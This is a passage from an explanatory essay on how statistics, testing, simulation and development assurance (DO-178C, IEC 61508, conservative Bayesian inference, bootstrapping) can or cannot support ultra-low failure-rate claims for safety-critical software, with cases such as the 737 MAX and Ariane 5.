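Butler and Finelli work out the time needed for a slightly different kind of test, in which engineers run several copies of a system, replace any that fail, and stop after a chosen number of failures. Their requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, so the average time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. If the test stops at the first failure, its expected duration is as follows:

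| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (about 1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours (about 11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (about 114 years) |

They add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten copies on test. Stopping at the first failure also makes the test unreliable, because the time of a single failure depends heavily on chance. If the testers set the pass mark so that they reject a system that meets the requirement only 5 per cent of the time, they will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that risk to about 1 per cent, but the test would then be expected to take 342 years, even with 10,000 copies. A failure-free test of 10,000 copies would take just as long to give 95 per cent confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

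Some systems can be tested faster than they operate. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 16 days. At one input an hour it is nearly 32 years, and at one a minute about 1,900 years. A flight-control system typically receives ten or more inputs a second, a rate the tester can't change. Butler and Finelli consider even the shorter times optimistic, because slower systems usually need more computing for each input and a person or another program has to check every answer.

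### What a failure does to the bound

Each failure in a record of t hours raises the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate, from 3.0/t with none to about 4.7/t with one and 6.3/t with two. A record with one failure would have to total about 4.7 billion hours, instead of 3 billion, to support 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the Bayesian formula, each failure adds 1 to the exponent a. For an observer who began in ignorance, one failure reduces the chance that the system will run without failure for another period as long as the test from a half to a quarter.

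STAT T&E COE (2013), a guide for testers of US defence equipment, uses the example of a drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. A common rule of thumb is to test for three times the requirement, or 300 hours, and allow one failure. Passing this test gives only 80 per cent confidence, because a drone that just met the requirement would have at most one failure in 300 hours about 20 per cent of the time. If no failures were allowed, passing the same test would give 95 per cent confidence.

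These calculations assume that the system stays the same after the failure. In a safety-critical system, the regulator will usually insist that the developers find and remove the fault, so part of the record then comes from an earlier version of the program. Littlewood and Wright met this problem in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Assuming no prior knowledge of its failure rate, the testers needed 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99 per cent confident that it met this target, and they had to decide what to require if it failed partway through.

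One proposal was to repair the software, treat it as new and repeat the same test. This seems strict, since it gives no credit for the earlier successes. But it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor workmanship or an unusually difficult problem. A developer who keeps repeating the test will eventually pass by luck, even without fixing anything. Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole history and require a total of 6,635 demands after one failure and 8,402 after two. The length of the next test then depends on when the first failure occurred:

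| First failure occurred on demand | Further failure-free demands required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The second test is longer than the original if the failure came early and shorter if it came late, because the successes before the failure still count.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their method does not account for a repair that introduces a new fault. Littlewood later gave this more weight, arguing that a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount and that the only good evidence against this is a long run without failure afterwards. He recommended counting only the failure-free period since the last repair. The two approaches guard against different dangers, and a cautious regulator could require whichever test is longer. For the reactor software, that would mean at least another 4,602 demands after every repair.

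### Extrapolating from debugging

Developers usually find and remove many faults before a system enters service. A *reliability growth model* estimates how reliable the program is after the latest repair by fitting a curve to the times between failures. The trend may predict a very low failure rate, so the model seems to offer a way to avoid a long final test.

Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 seconds and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 seconds and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. The total running time had grown from about 22 to 70 times the estimated time to the next failure, so each further improvement took proportionally more testing.

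This happens because faults differ in how often they cause failures, and testing tends to expose those that cause failures most often first. As debugging continues, failures become rarer and each repair removes a smaller part of the remaining failure rate. Littlewood cites a 1984 study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of them barely changes the failure rate, but a program with a thousand such faults would fail about once every five years.

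Butler and Finelli tested the limits of a growth model. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed faults from six programs one at a time and measured the probability of failure per input after each repair. For one program, this probability fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these values implied that each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

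The target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second, allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued unchanged, the program would reach this level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that fault alone would take about 340,000 years at the same input rate. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

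The extrapolation favors the growth model. The line assumes that each repair cuts the program's failure probability by a factor of four, but between the third and sixth repairs the probability fell by a factor of only about 1.5 per repair. Even if the line were right, the developers would have to wait for each rare failure before they could repair its cause.

### Rare-event simulation

Computers are much faster than they were when Butler and Finelli wrote, so simulation can make some once-impractical tests practical. The protection system of a nuclear reactor proposed for the UK was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10⁹. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free demands. If 1,000 computers each simulated one demand a second, they would finish in about five weeks.

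*Rare-event simulation* reduces the number of runs further by concentrating on those that come close to failing. One version, called multilevel splitting, breaks a very small probability into a series of larger ones. Suppose the failure is a collision, and the simulator records the smallest gap between the car and any other vehicle. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 drives and find the gap that only a tenth of them went below, perhaps five metres.
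2. Take those 100 drives from the moment they crossed the five-metre mark and continue each one ten times, with fresh random behaviour by the surrounding traffic.
3. Find the smaller gap that a tenth of the new drives went below, and repeat.

If reaching a collision takes nine such steps, the estimated probability of a collision is (1/10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹ per drive. The tester has simulated about 9,000 drives, and in ideal conditions the estimate would typically be within about 30 per cent of the true value. Ordinary random simulation would need more than 10 billion drives for the same precision.

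Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a more elaborate version that replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual weights and uses the slope of the safety measure to steer the simulations towards failure. According to their analysis, when the failure probability falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, the computation needed rises a thousandfold for ordinary simulation but only about fourfold for their method.

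They tested their method on a simulated rocket that had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad in gusty wind. Fifty million ordinary simulations gave a failure probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. With at most 100,000 simulations, their method had a typical error of about 10 per cent, compared with more than 100 per cent for ordinary simulation. In another experiment, two neural-network controllers for a racing game had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one had a disastrously low score in about 25 of every million races and the other in about 10.

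The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failure, and that measure must change gradually, as the gap between two cars does. If a program runs perfectly until one particular combination of inputs crashes it, there are no near misses to guide the simulation. Even with a gradual measure, a rare-event method can have larger errors than ordinary simulation, as two simpler ones did in a test with a simulated car climbing a hill.

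The hill-climbing test also shows how much the result depends on the assumed conditions. Other researchers had mathematically proved that the car's neural-network controller would succeed from any starting position in a given range if the car began at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, and the controller failed about 16 times in a million. That rate holds only for the distribution of speeds they chose. They assume throughout that the tester knows how often each situation occurs, and they warn that a difference between the simulated and real distributions could make people overconfident.

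A simulator may also leave out a dangerous situation. If engineers had simulated a billion Boeing 777 approaches before the Heathrow accident without modelling ice in the fuel pipes, the simulation could not have shown that danger. To claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from simulation, the builders therefore need grounds for believing that dangerous situations missing from the simulator occur less than about once in a billion hours. Running the simulator for longer provides no evidence of this.

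Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reach a similar view in a review of their earlier work. They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the equipment that supplies the test inputs and the method for judging each response. If that method always accepts a particular kind of wrong response, even 3 billion demands without a recorded failure provide no evidence that such failures are rare.

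### Failure rates within reach

Some people cite Littlewood and Strigini as having shown that nobody can support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They reject this reading. They set no universal limit, because the feasible figure depends on the system, the money available and the confidence required. The 3/t bound does, however, show what typical amounts of testing and service can support:

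| Record without a failure | Exposure | 95 per cent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One copy tested for a year | 8,760 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| 100 copies tested for a year | 876,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 1,000 aircraft in service for a year | 3.3 million hours | 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years | 100 million hours | 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Shutdown system tested on 30,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 10⁻⁴ per demand |

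For a system that acts on demand, testing can readily show a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, and an extensive test can show 10⁻⁴. Littlewood estimates that 99 per cent confidence in these figures requires about 4,600 and 46,000 failure-free demands respectively. Littlewood and Strigini cited UK nuclear industry guidelines in 1993 that did not allow anyone to assume a probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

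For a system in continuous control, testing before service can support a failure rate of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, depending on how many copies the builders can run. That range includes the aviation limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to support, or about 34 copies running for a year. Supporting the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous condition takes 30 million hours, or about nine years of service for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. The road target of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires the same number of hours.

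A fleet can therefore provide evidence for failure rates that no test programme could support, but only by carrying passengers while the rate is still unknown. After a first year without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate for the fleet in the table is 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A system that failed that often would cause about 90 catastrophes over the fleet's 30 years.

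## How knowledge of a software design strengthens a test record

A failure-free test record supports only weak predictions when the analyst knows nothing else about the system. The builders of aircraft software usually know much more, because they have written down what the program must do, reviewed every line and tested each part against its purpose. This work can make it likely that the program has no dangerous faults, and a program without such faults never fails dangerously. An analyst who combines that likelihood with the test record can make much stronger predictions than the record alone supports.

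### Why copies of a program fail together

Software does not wear out, so all its faults are design faults, and running identical copies of a program gives no protection against them. One remedy is *multi-version programming*, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. This would be very effective if the programs failed independently, but Butler and Finelli see no good reason to assume they do. Physical separation isolates hardware components, but it has no effect on programming mistakes, which come from human reasoning, so teams that never meet can still misread the specification in the same way.

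In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000. If their failures had been independent, two typical versions would have failed together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were far more common, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence. Other researchers obtained the same result, although Butler and Finelli note some debate over the credibility of these experiments.

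Programs can fail together even if their programmers make mistakes independently, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program has a 7 per cent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 7 inputs in 10,000, as in the experiment. But two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² of inputs, or about 1 in 20,000, which is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent.

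In this example, a majority vote among three programs would fail about a fifth as often as a single program, so multi-version programming still helps. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, report that the average benefit in the Knight and Leveson experiment was considerable, and mention aircraft flight controls and railway signalling that have used the method and proved very reliable. The benefit for a particular system is hard to calculate because an assessor would need to know how strongly the versions' failures are linked. Burns and Littlewood consider measuring that link essentially as hard as assessing the whole system as a black box.

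### Development assurance under DO-178C

Aviation relies mainly on development assurance to keep faults out of the program. Under DO-178C, each piece of software gets a level according to the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code's structure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for each level.

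| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision must affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing. Raising them in flight could cause a crash, so the developers might require the control software to raise them only if the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and the pilot has either armed the spoilers or selected reverse thrust.

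The developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record the links between them. Reviewers can follow the links downwards to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or upwards to find code that has no corresponding requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. For the spoilers, one test in which all three conditions are true would run the command that raises them. A second test, with no weight on the wheels, would make the decision false. The program would pass both tests even if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", requiring the pilot both to arm the spoilers and to select reverse thrust. Level A requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome while the others stay fixed.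 Here that takes four of the eight possible combinations, and two of those four tests would expose the mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same kind of work more generally, as three tasks:

- **Intent:** show that the specification satisfies the requirements, given what the developers assume about the surroundings. For the spoilers, the specification must define how the software recognises weight on the wheels, and that definition must be right on a wet runway as well as a dry one.
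- **Correctness:** show that the code does what the specification describes.
- **Innocuity:** show that any code not derived from the requirements does no harm. A developer who needs one function may install a whole library, and the unused parts must not interfere.

All three tasks start from the requirements. Before starting them, the developers must show that a system meeting the requirements would be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby call this validation, and they think identifying the assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the project.

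### The 737 MAX

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles. MCAS took its readings from one angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

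MCAS did what its specification required, but Boeing's safety analysis wrongly assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds, using an existing procedure. On that assumption, a false activation would not be catastrophic, and the design could depend on a single sensor. In the actual flights, the bad sensor reading also set off several other warnings, and MCAS activated again after the pilots had corrected it. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS.

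More thorough testing of the code against its specification would not have revealed this problem. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) had already advised that if a safety claim assumes pilots will behave in a certain way, the analysis must include their training and the probability of human error. According to the same report, situations that the specification did not cover, or for which it prescribed the wrong behaviour, cause far more failures than coding errors.

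### The missing link to a failure rate

Even when the requirements are right, nobody has shown that following DO-178C produces a particular failure rate. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) write that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will keep the rate below a given threshold. The National Research Council considers the link between a good process and a good product too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. The objectives also change little as the targets become stricter. Moving from Level B to Level A adds two objectives and more independent checking, but the allowed probability of the failure condition falls by a factor of a hundred.

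The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows how hard it can be to justify a reliability figure from development evidence. The software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence from development and analysis justified this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the lower claim based on the development evidence, and extensive testing after the licensing supported it, but this target was a million times less strict than the most demanding ones in aviation.

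Rushby and colleagues argue instead that development assurance gives an assessor grounds for believing that the program contains no dangerous faults, and that more assurance makes that belief stronger. Most of the work involves examining documents and code without running the program, so it cannot measure how often the program fails. On this view, developers of Level A and Level B software both aim to leave no faults that could cause the failure in question, and the extra work for Level A gives more confidence that they have succeeded. Rushby and colleagues contend that this is the first scientific explanation of why certification in commercial aviation works, but they presented it as a theory still to be tested, since nobody had measured how much confidence the DO-178C objectives deserve.

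### From fault-freedom to a failure probability

Let q be the probability that a program has no fault that could cause a particular dangerous failure. If it does have such a fault, let p be its probability of failing on a given flight. The probability that the program survives n flights is

P(survive n flights) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. An assessor who gives a program a 90 per cent chance of being fault-free can therefore predict at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail. Strigini and Povyakalo compare this with an ordinary reliability claim, which would need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per demand to give 90 per cent confidence that a system will get through a lifetime of 10,000 demands without failing.

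They do not think that regulators or the public would accept a value of q by itself, because it does not limit the danger if the program is faulty. If q is 0.9 and a faulty program would fail on 1 per cent of flights, the chance of a catastrophe on the first flight is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Wright warned that high confidence in a low failure probability leaves the same gap. Bishop and colleagues show that the overall probability of failure on a demand could be slightly more than 0.01 even if an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵. Testing can narrow the gap by limiting how high a faulty program's failure probability could be.

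### Conservative Bayesian inference

To combine q with a test record, we need to know how a faulty program would have performed in the test, which we usually don't. *Conservative Bayesian inference* therefore assumes whatever performance would give the most pessimistic prediction.

Let x be the probability that a faulty program would get through the test without failing. If its failure rate is constant, it has a probability of x¹¹ of surviving both the test and a further period ten times as long. A fault-free program survives both with certainty. By Bayes' theorem, a program that has passed the test has this probability of surviving the further period:

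(q + (1 − q)x¹¹) / (q + (1 − q)x)

If x is close to 0, almost any faulty program would have failed the test, so a program that passed is almost certainly fault-free. If x is close to 1, a faulty program fails so rarely that it probably won't fail in the further period either. The worst case lies in between, where a faulty program is reliable enough to pass the test but not to run much longer without failing. For q = 0.95, the expression reaches its minimum of about 0.96 at x ≈ 0.78.

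An example of 1,000 programs, each with q equal to 0.95, shows where this number comes from. On average, 950 are fault-free and 50 are faulty. In the worst case, about 39 of the faulty programs pass the test, so 989 programs pass. About 36 of those 39 then fail during the further period, which leaves 953 survivors out of 989, or 96 per cent. An observer who at first knew nothing about the failure rate would give a program with the same record only a 9 per cent chance of surviving a further period ten times as long as the test.

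The calculation assumes that all faulty programs have the same failure probability, x. If some are much worse than others, the test removes the worst, and those that pass are better than average. Assuming identical programs with the same average chance of passing therefore makes the prediction more pessimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this holds for any distribution of failure probabilities. An assessor can therefore use the method without specifying the distribution, which few assessors could describe credibly.

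The lowest possible chance of surviving a further period depends on q and on the length of the period compared with the test:

| Starting belief | Same length as the test | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the failure rate | 50.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| q = 0.5 | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| q = 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| q = 0.95 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| q = 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

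Over long periods, each figure falls back towards q, so most of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test. With q = 0.95, the test raises the guaranteed chance of surviving a period ten times as long as the test by only 1.4 percentage points. The test adds much more confidence about the near future. Without it, the 5 per cent of programs with faults might all fail in the first hour, but after 10,000 failure-free hours, the worst-case probability of a failure in the next 100 hours is about 0.02 per cent.

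A starting belief that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic answer. Suppose an assessor sets q at 0.5 and treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 per demand as equally likely for a faulty program. A faulty program would then almost certainly fail in testing, because it would fail on half of all demands on average. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the assessor therefore calculates a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000, compared with 59.6 per cent under the conservative method. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of this starting belief deceptive.

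A single dangerous failure caused by a design fault reduces the probability of fault-freedom to zero. Since the assessor has assumed nothing else about how a faulty program behaves, the worst case is now a program that fails very often. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because people normally respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product and looking for the fault.

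*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records with failures. The assessor must also state how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of several ranges. Further successes can then rebuild confidence. But the guaranteed chance of surviving a very long future period still falls to zero, because software that has failed cannot be fault-free.

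The simple calculation also treats the tests as independent. If they resemble one another, a faulty program may pass all of them for the same reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70 per cent confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. Even if the tests might be correlated, each further success raises the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. However, this confidence approaches a limit short of certainty, because a faulty system tested in only one way could also produce a long run of successes.

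### Bootstrapping from one period to the next

Aircraft software may run for up to a billion hours over the life of a type, so testing for even a tenth of that time is impractical. *Bootstrapping* avoids such a test by requiring confidence in only the next period of use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a new system might accumulate 100,000 hours in its first year. With q = 0.95, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support that year at the 96 per cent level. If the year passes without a failure, its hours add to the record and support a longer period of use with a larger fleet.

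If every period lasts ten times as long as the record so far, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Failure-free hours at the start | Hours in the stage | Worst-case chance of a failure | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.6% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 110,000 | 1.1 million | 3.6% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1.21 million | 12.1 million | 3.6% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 13.3 million | 133 million | 3.6% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

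Only a faulty program can fail, so if q really is 0.95, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 5 per cent. The four chances of 3.6 per cent therefore cannot be added to give 14 per cent.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) also includes changes in fleet size in its calculation. Suppose the record supports a further period five times as long, measured in vehicle-hours. If the fleet stays the same size, two months of safe operation support the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, future hours accumulate faster than past ones did, so a year of safe operation supports only about another year and a half. If the factory quadruples its output after five years, the supported period drops from about 7.2 years to 4.5. The operator can keep the risk within a chosen limit by slowing production.

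Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-car safety, objects to bootstrapping on public roads. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects it when it rests only on accumulated driving but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. Koopman's own summary of a talk, *SCSC Talk* (2022), goes further and includes arguments from "probably perfect" software among those that expose road users to undue risk. His slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". He proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, not on vehicle testing.

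Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face more risk. In the example, the average worst-case risk per hour is about eleven times higher in the first stage than in the second. They still consider bootstrapping ethically sound, as long as the initial risk is already tolerable. Successful operation then reduces the estimated risk further, in keeping with the ALARP principle.

Whether the initial risk is tolerable depends on the standard. An average of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is 360 times the usual aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But a passenger who flies 20 hours in the first year faces a risk of death of about 7 in a million, well below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. A pilot who flies 800 hours faces a risk of about 3 in 10,000, below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. ALARP would still require the builder to consider further precautions, but doubling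 the testing to 20,000 hours would only reduce the chance of a failure in the first stage from 3.6 to 3.0 per cent.

These figures also depend on q. If the assessor should have given the software only a 50 per cent chance of being fault-free, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first stage is 40 per cent, and the pilot's risk rises to about 3 in 1,000, three times the limit. Koopman's objection is strongest when builders choose an optimistic q, because early users and bystanders bear the consequences.

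Bootstrapping must also account for failures and changes to the software. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. An update creates a new program, so its builders must justify using the old program's record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods that let an assessor use earlier operation as evidence if there are grounds to believe the change was an improvement.

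### What must justify q

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to argue for a value of q. One is for the developers to estimate how many faults the program had before verification and what proportion of them verification would catch. If a program of this kind typically has five dangerous faults and the checks remove 99 per cent of them, an average of 0.05 remain. If the faults occur independently, q, the chance that none remain, is e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 95 per cent. If the checks remove only 90 per cent, an average of 0.5 remain and q falls to about 61 per cent. The developers therefore need good data on how effective their checks are, and Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that such data are not widely available.

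Alternatively, the developers could point to similar products that the same organisation built in the same way and that proved fault-free. This requires a record of earlier products rather than operating hours. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of an organisation's products are fault-free, an assessor would need 59 earlier products without a dangerous fault. Few organisations have built that many similar flight-control systems. The assessor must also judge whether the new product is similar enough to the earlier ones for their record to apply.

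Even the old products may contain faults that haven't caused a failure yet. Strigini and Povyakalo propose replacing fault-freedom with a very low failure rate. For example, 30 million failure-free hours support a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for an earlier product. If the new product is as good, that rate adds at most about one percentage point to the chance of a failure in its first 100,000 hours. Over 100 million hours, the same rate would allow ten failures. A low failure rate can therefore support the early stages of bootstrapping, but a claim about the whole life of an aircraft type needs a much lower rate or real confidence in fault-freedom.

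The definition of a fault must also match the safety claim. A subcontractor may reasonably count only departures from its specification as faults. An assessor using that definition could have given the MCAS software a high q, yet the software helped to cause two crashes. The value of q can limit the risk of an accident only if the assessor also allows for errors in the requirements or the assumptions behind them.

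In practice, q will often depend on expert judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people tend to estimate probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. An assessor of safety-critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Some past judgements have been seriously wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and verification. A high q is easiest to defend for a program simple enough for people to analyse completely. Whether a high q can be justified for a trained neural network is a separate question.

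## When a past record carries over to future operation

The 3/t bound and conservative Bayesian inference both treat past operation as a sample of what will come next. This is reasonable only under four assumptions. The system must stay the same, and it must meet the same situations as often as before, so that its *operational profile* does not change. Someone must have noticed and counted every failure. Finally, the chance of failure must not grow as damage or stored data builds up. Analysts have to confirm these assumptions from what they know about the system and its use, because the record cannot confirm them and can look perfect until one of them breaks.

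### What each assumption requires

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that a reliability claim applies only to the version tested, on the hardware used in the test. If a fleet logs a million hours while its software goes through ten versions, the current version may have run for only 100,000 of them. To count the other hours, the builders need to know which version ran when and what each change could affect. Retraining a neural network also changes the system, as does removing equipment that used to block the program's mistakes.

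Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs, must be identical in the old and new applications, because a small difference can be enough to cause failures. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating logs usually leave out maintenance sessions. If that combination occurs by chance once every 10,000 hours in a new application, the software will fail there at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, however long it ran elsewhere without failing.

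To rule this out, the builders must know everything the software responds to and how often each input will occur in the new application. Developers can be wrong about what their software responds to. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

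Missed failures raise the upper limit on the failure rate that a record can support. If operators report only one failure in ten, a record with no reported failures supports a limit of 30/t instead of 3/t. To justify 3/t, the analyst needs a dependable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones and must know what could hide a failure, such as a backup that takes over unnoticed.

The bound also assumes that the system is no more likely to fail in the next hour than in any earlier one. A counter that overflows after running for a long time breaks this assumption, and an error in handling dates can too. Daniels and Tudor point out that a program mishandling 29 February could have run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without a failure, and then every copy would have failed on the same day.

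Daniels and Tudor conclude that this assumption is unjustified for most software, though it may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that it can also hold for a reactor protection system that stores readings for a short time, provided the system returns to the same starting state after each demand, because the analyst can then treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. In either case, the analyst has to know what the program stores and when it clears that data, and an operating record does not contain this information.

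### Proven in use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a range of allowed failure rates. A component is *proven in use* if its operating record in earlier applications shows that it is reliable enough for a new one. An annex to the standard gives guidance on how long that record must be for existing software.

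The calculation is the same as for the 3/t bound, except that ln 100 replaces ln 20 for 99 per cent confidence:

t = ln 100 / λ ≈ 4.6 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, t is about 460,000 failure-free hours, or one year of continuous running for 53 copies. Ladkin and Littlewood give figures for four rates, which correspond to the upper limits of the four levels:

| Level | Failure rate must be below | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence |
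|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 460 million |

The annex's own table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, requires ten times as many hours for SIL 2 to SIL 4 because it uses the lowest rate in each range.

A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means an average of 100,000 hours between failures, and a system with exactly that rate has only a 37 per cent chance of running that long without one. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* therefore overstates the first figure above when it describes it as 99 per cent confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure.

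Ladkin and Littlewood report that, according to assessors, many developers want to put their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. In one typical case, a client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice the 46 million in the table.

Ladkin and Littlewood object that an operating system stores data from startup to shutdown, so everything it receives between them counts as a single input. Such a long sequence is very unlikely to have occurred twice. They argue that the new application would have to produce the same small set of sequences as the past record, and they see no way to show this. That demand seems too strong, since a sample can support a prediction without containing every future case. But past and future sequences must at least come from the same distribution, and 100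 million hours in office equipment would be weak evidence of how the operating system behaves when it controls a chemical plant.

According to the book chapter, an assessor cannot allow for a slightly different profile by slightly lowering confidence, because a tiny change in input can completely change a program's output. An engineer can make such an adjustment for the metal bracket, whose life shortens by about 38 per cent under a 10 per cent higher load.

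### Ariane 5 and a new trajectory

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Two identical inertial reference units measured the rocket's motion, and their software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. Furniss reported in FlightGlobal that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

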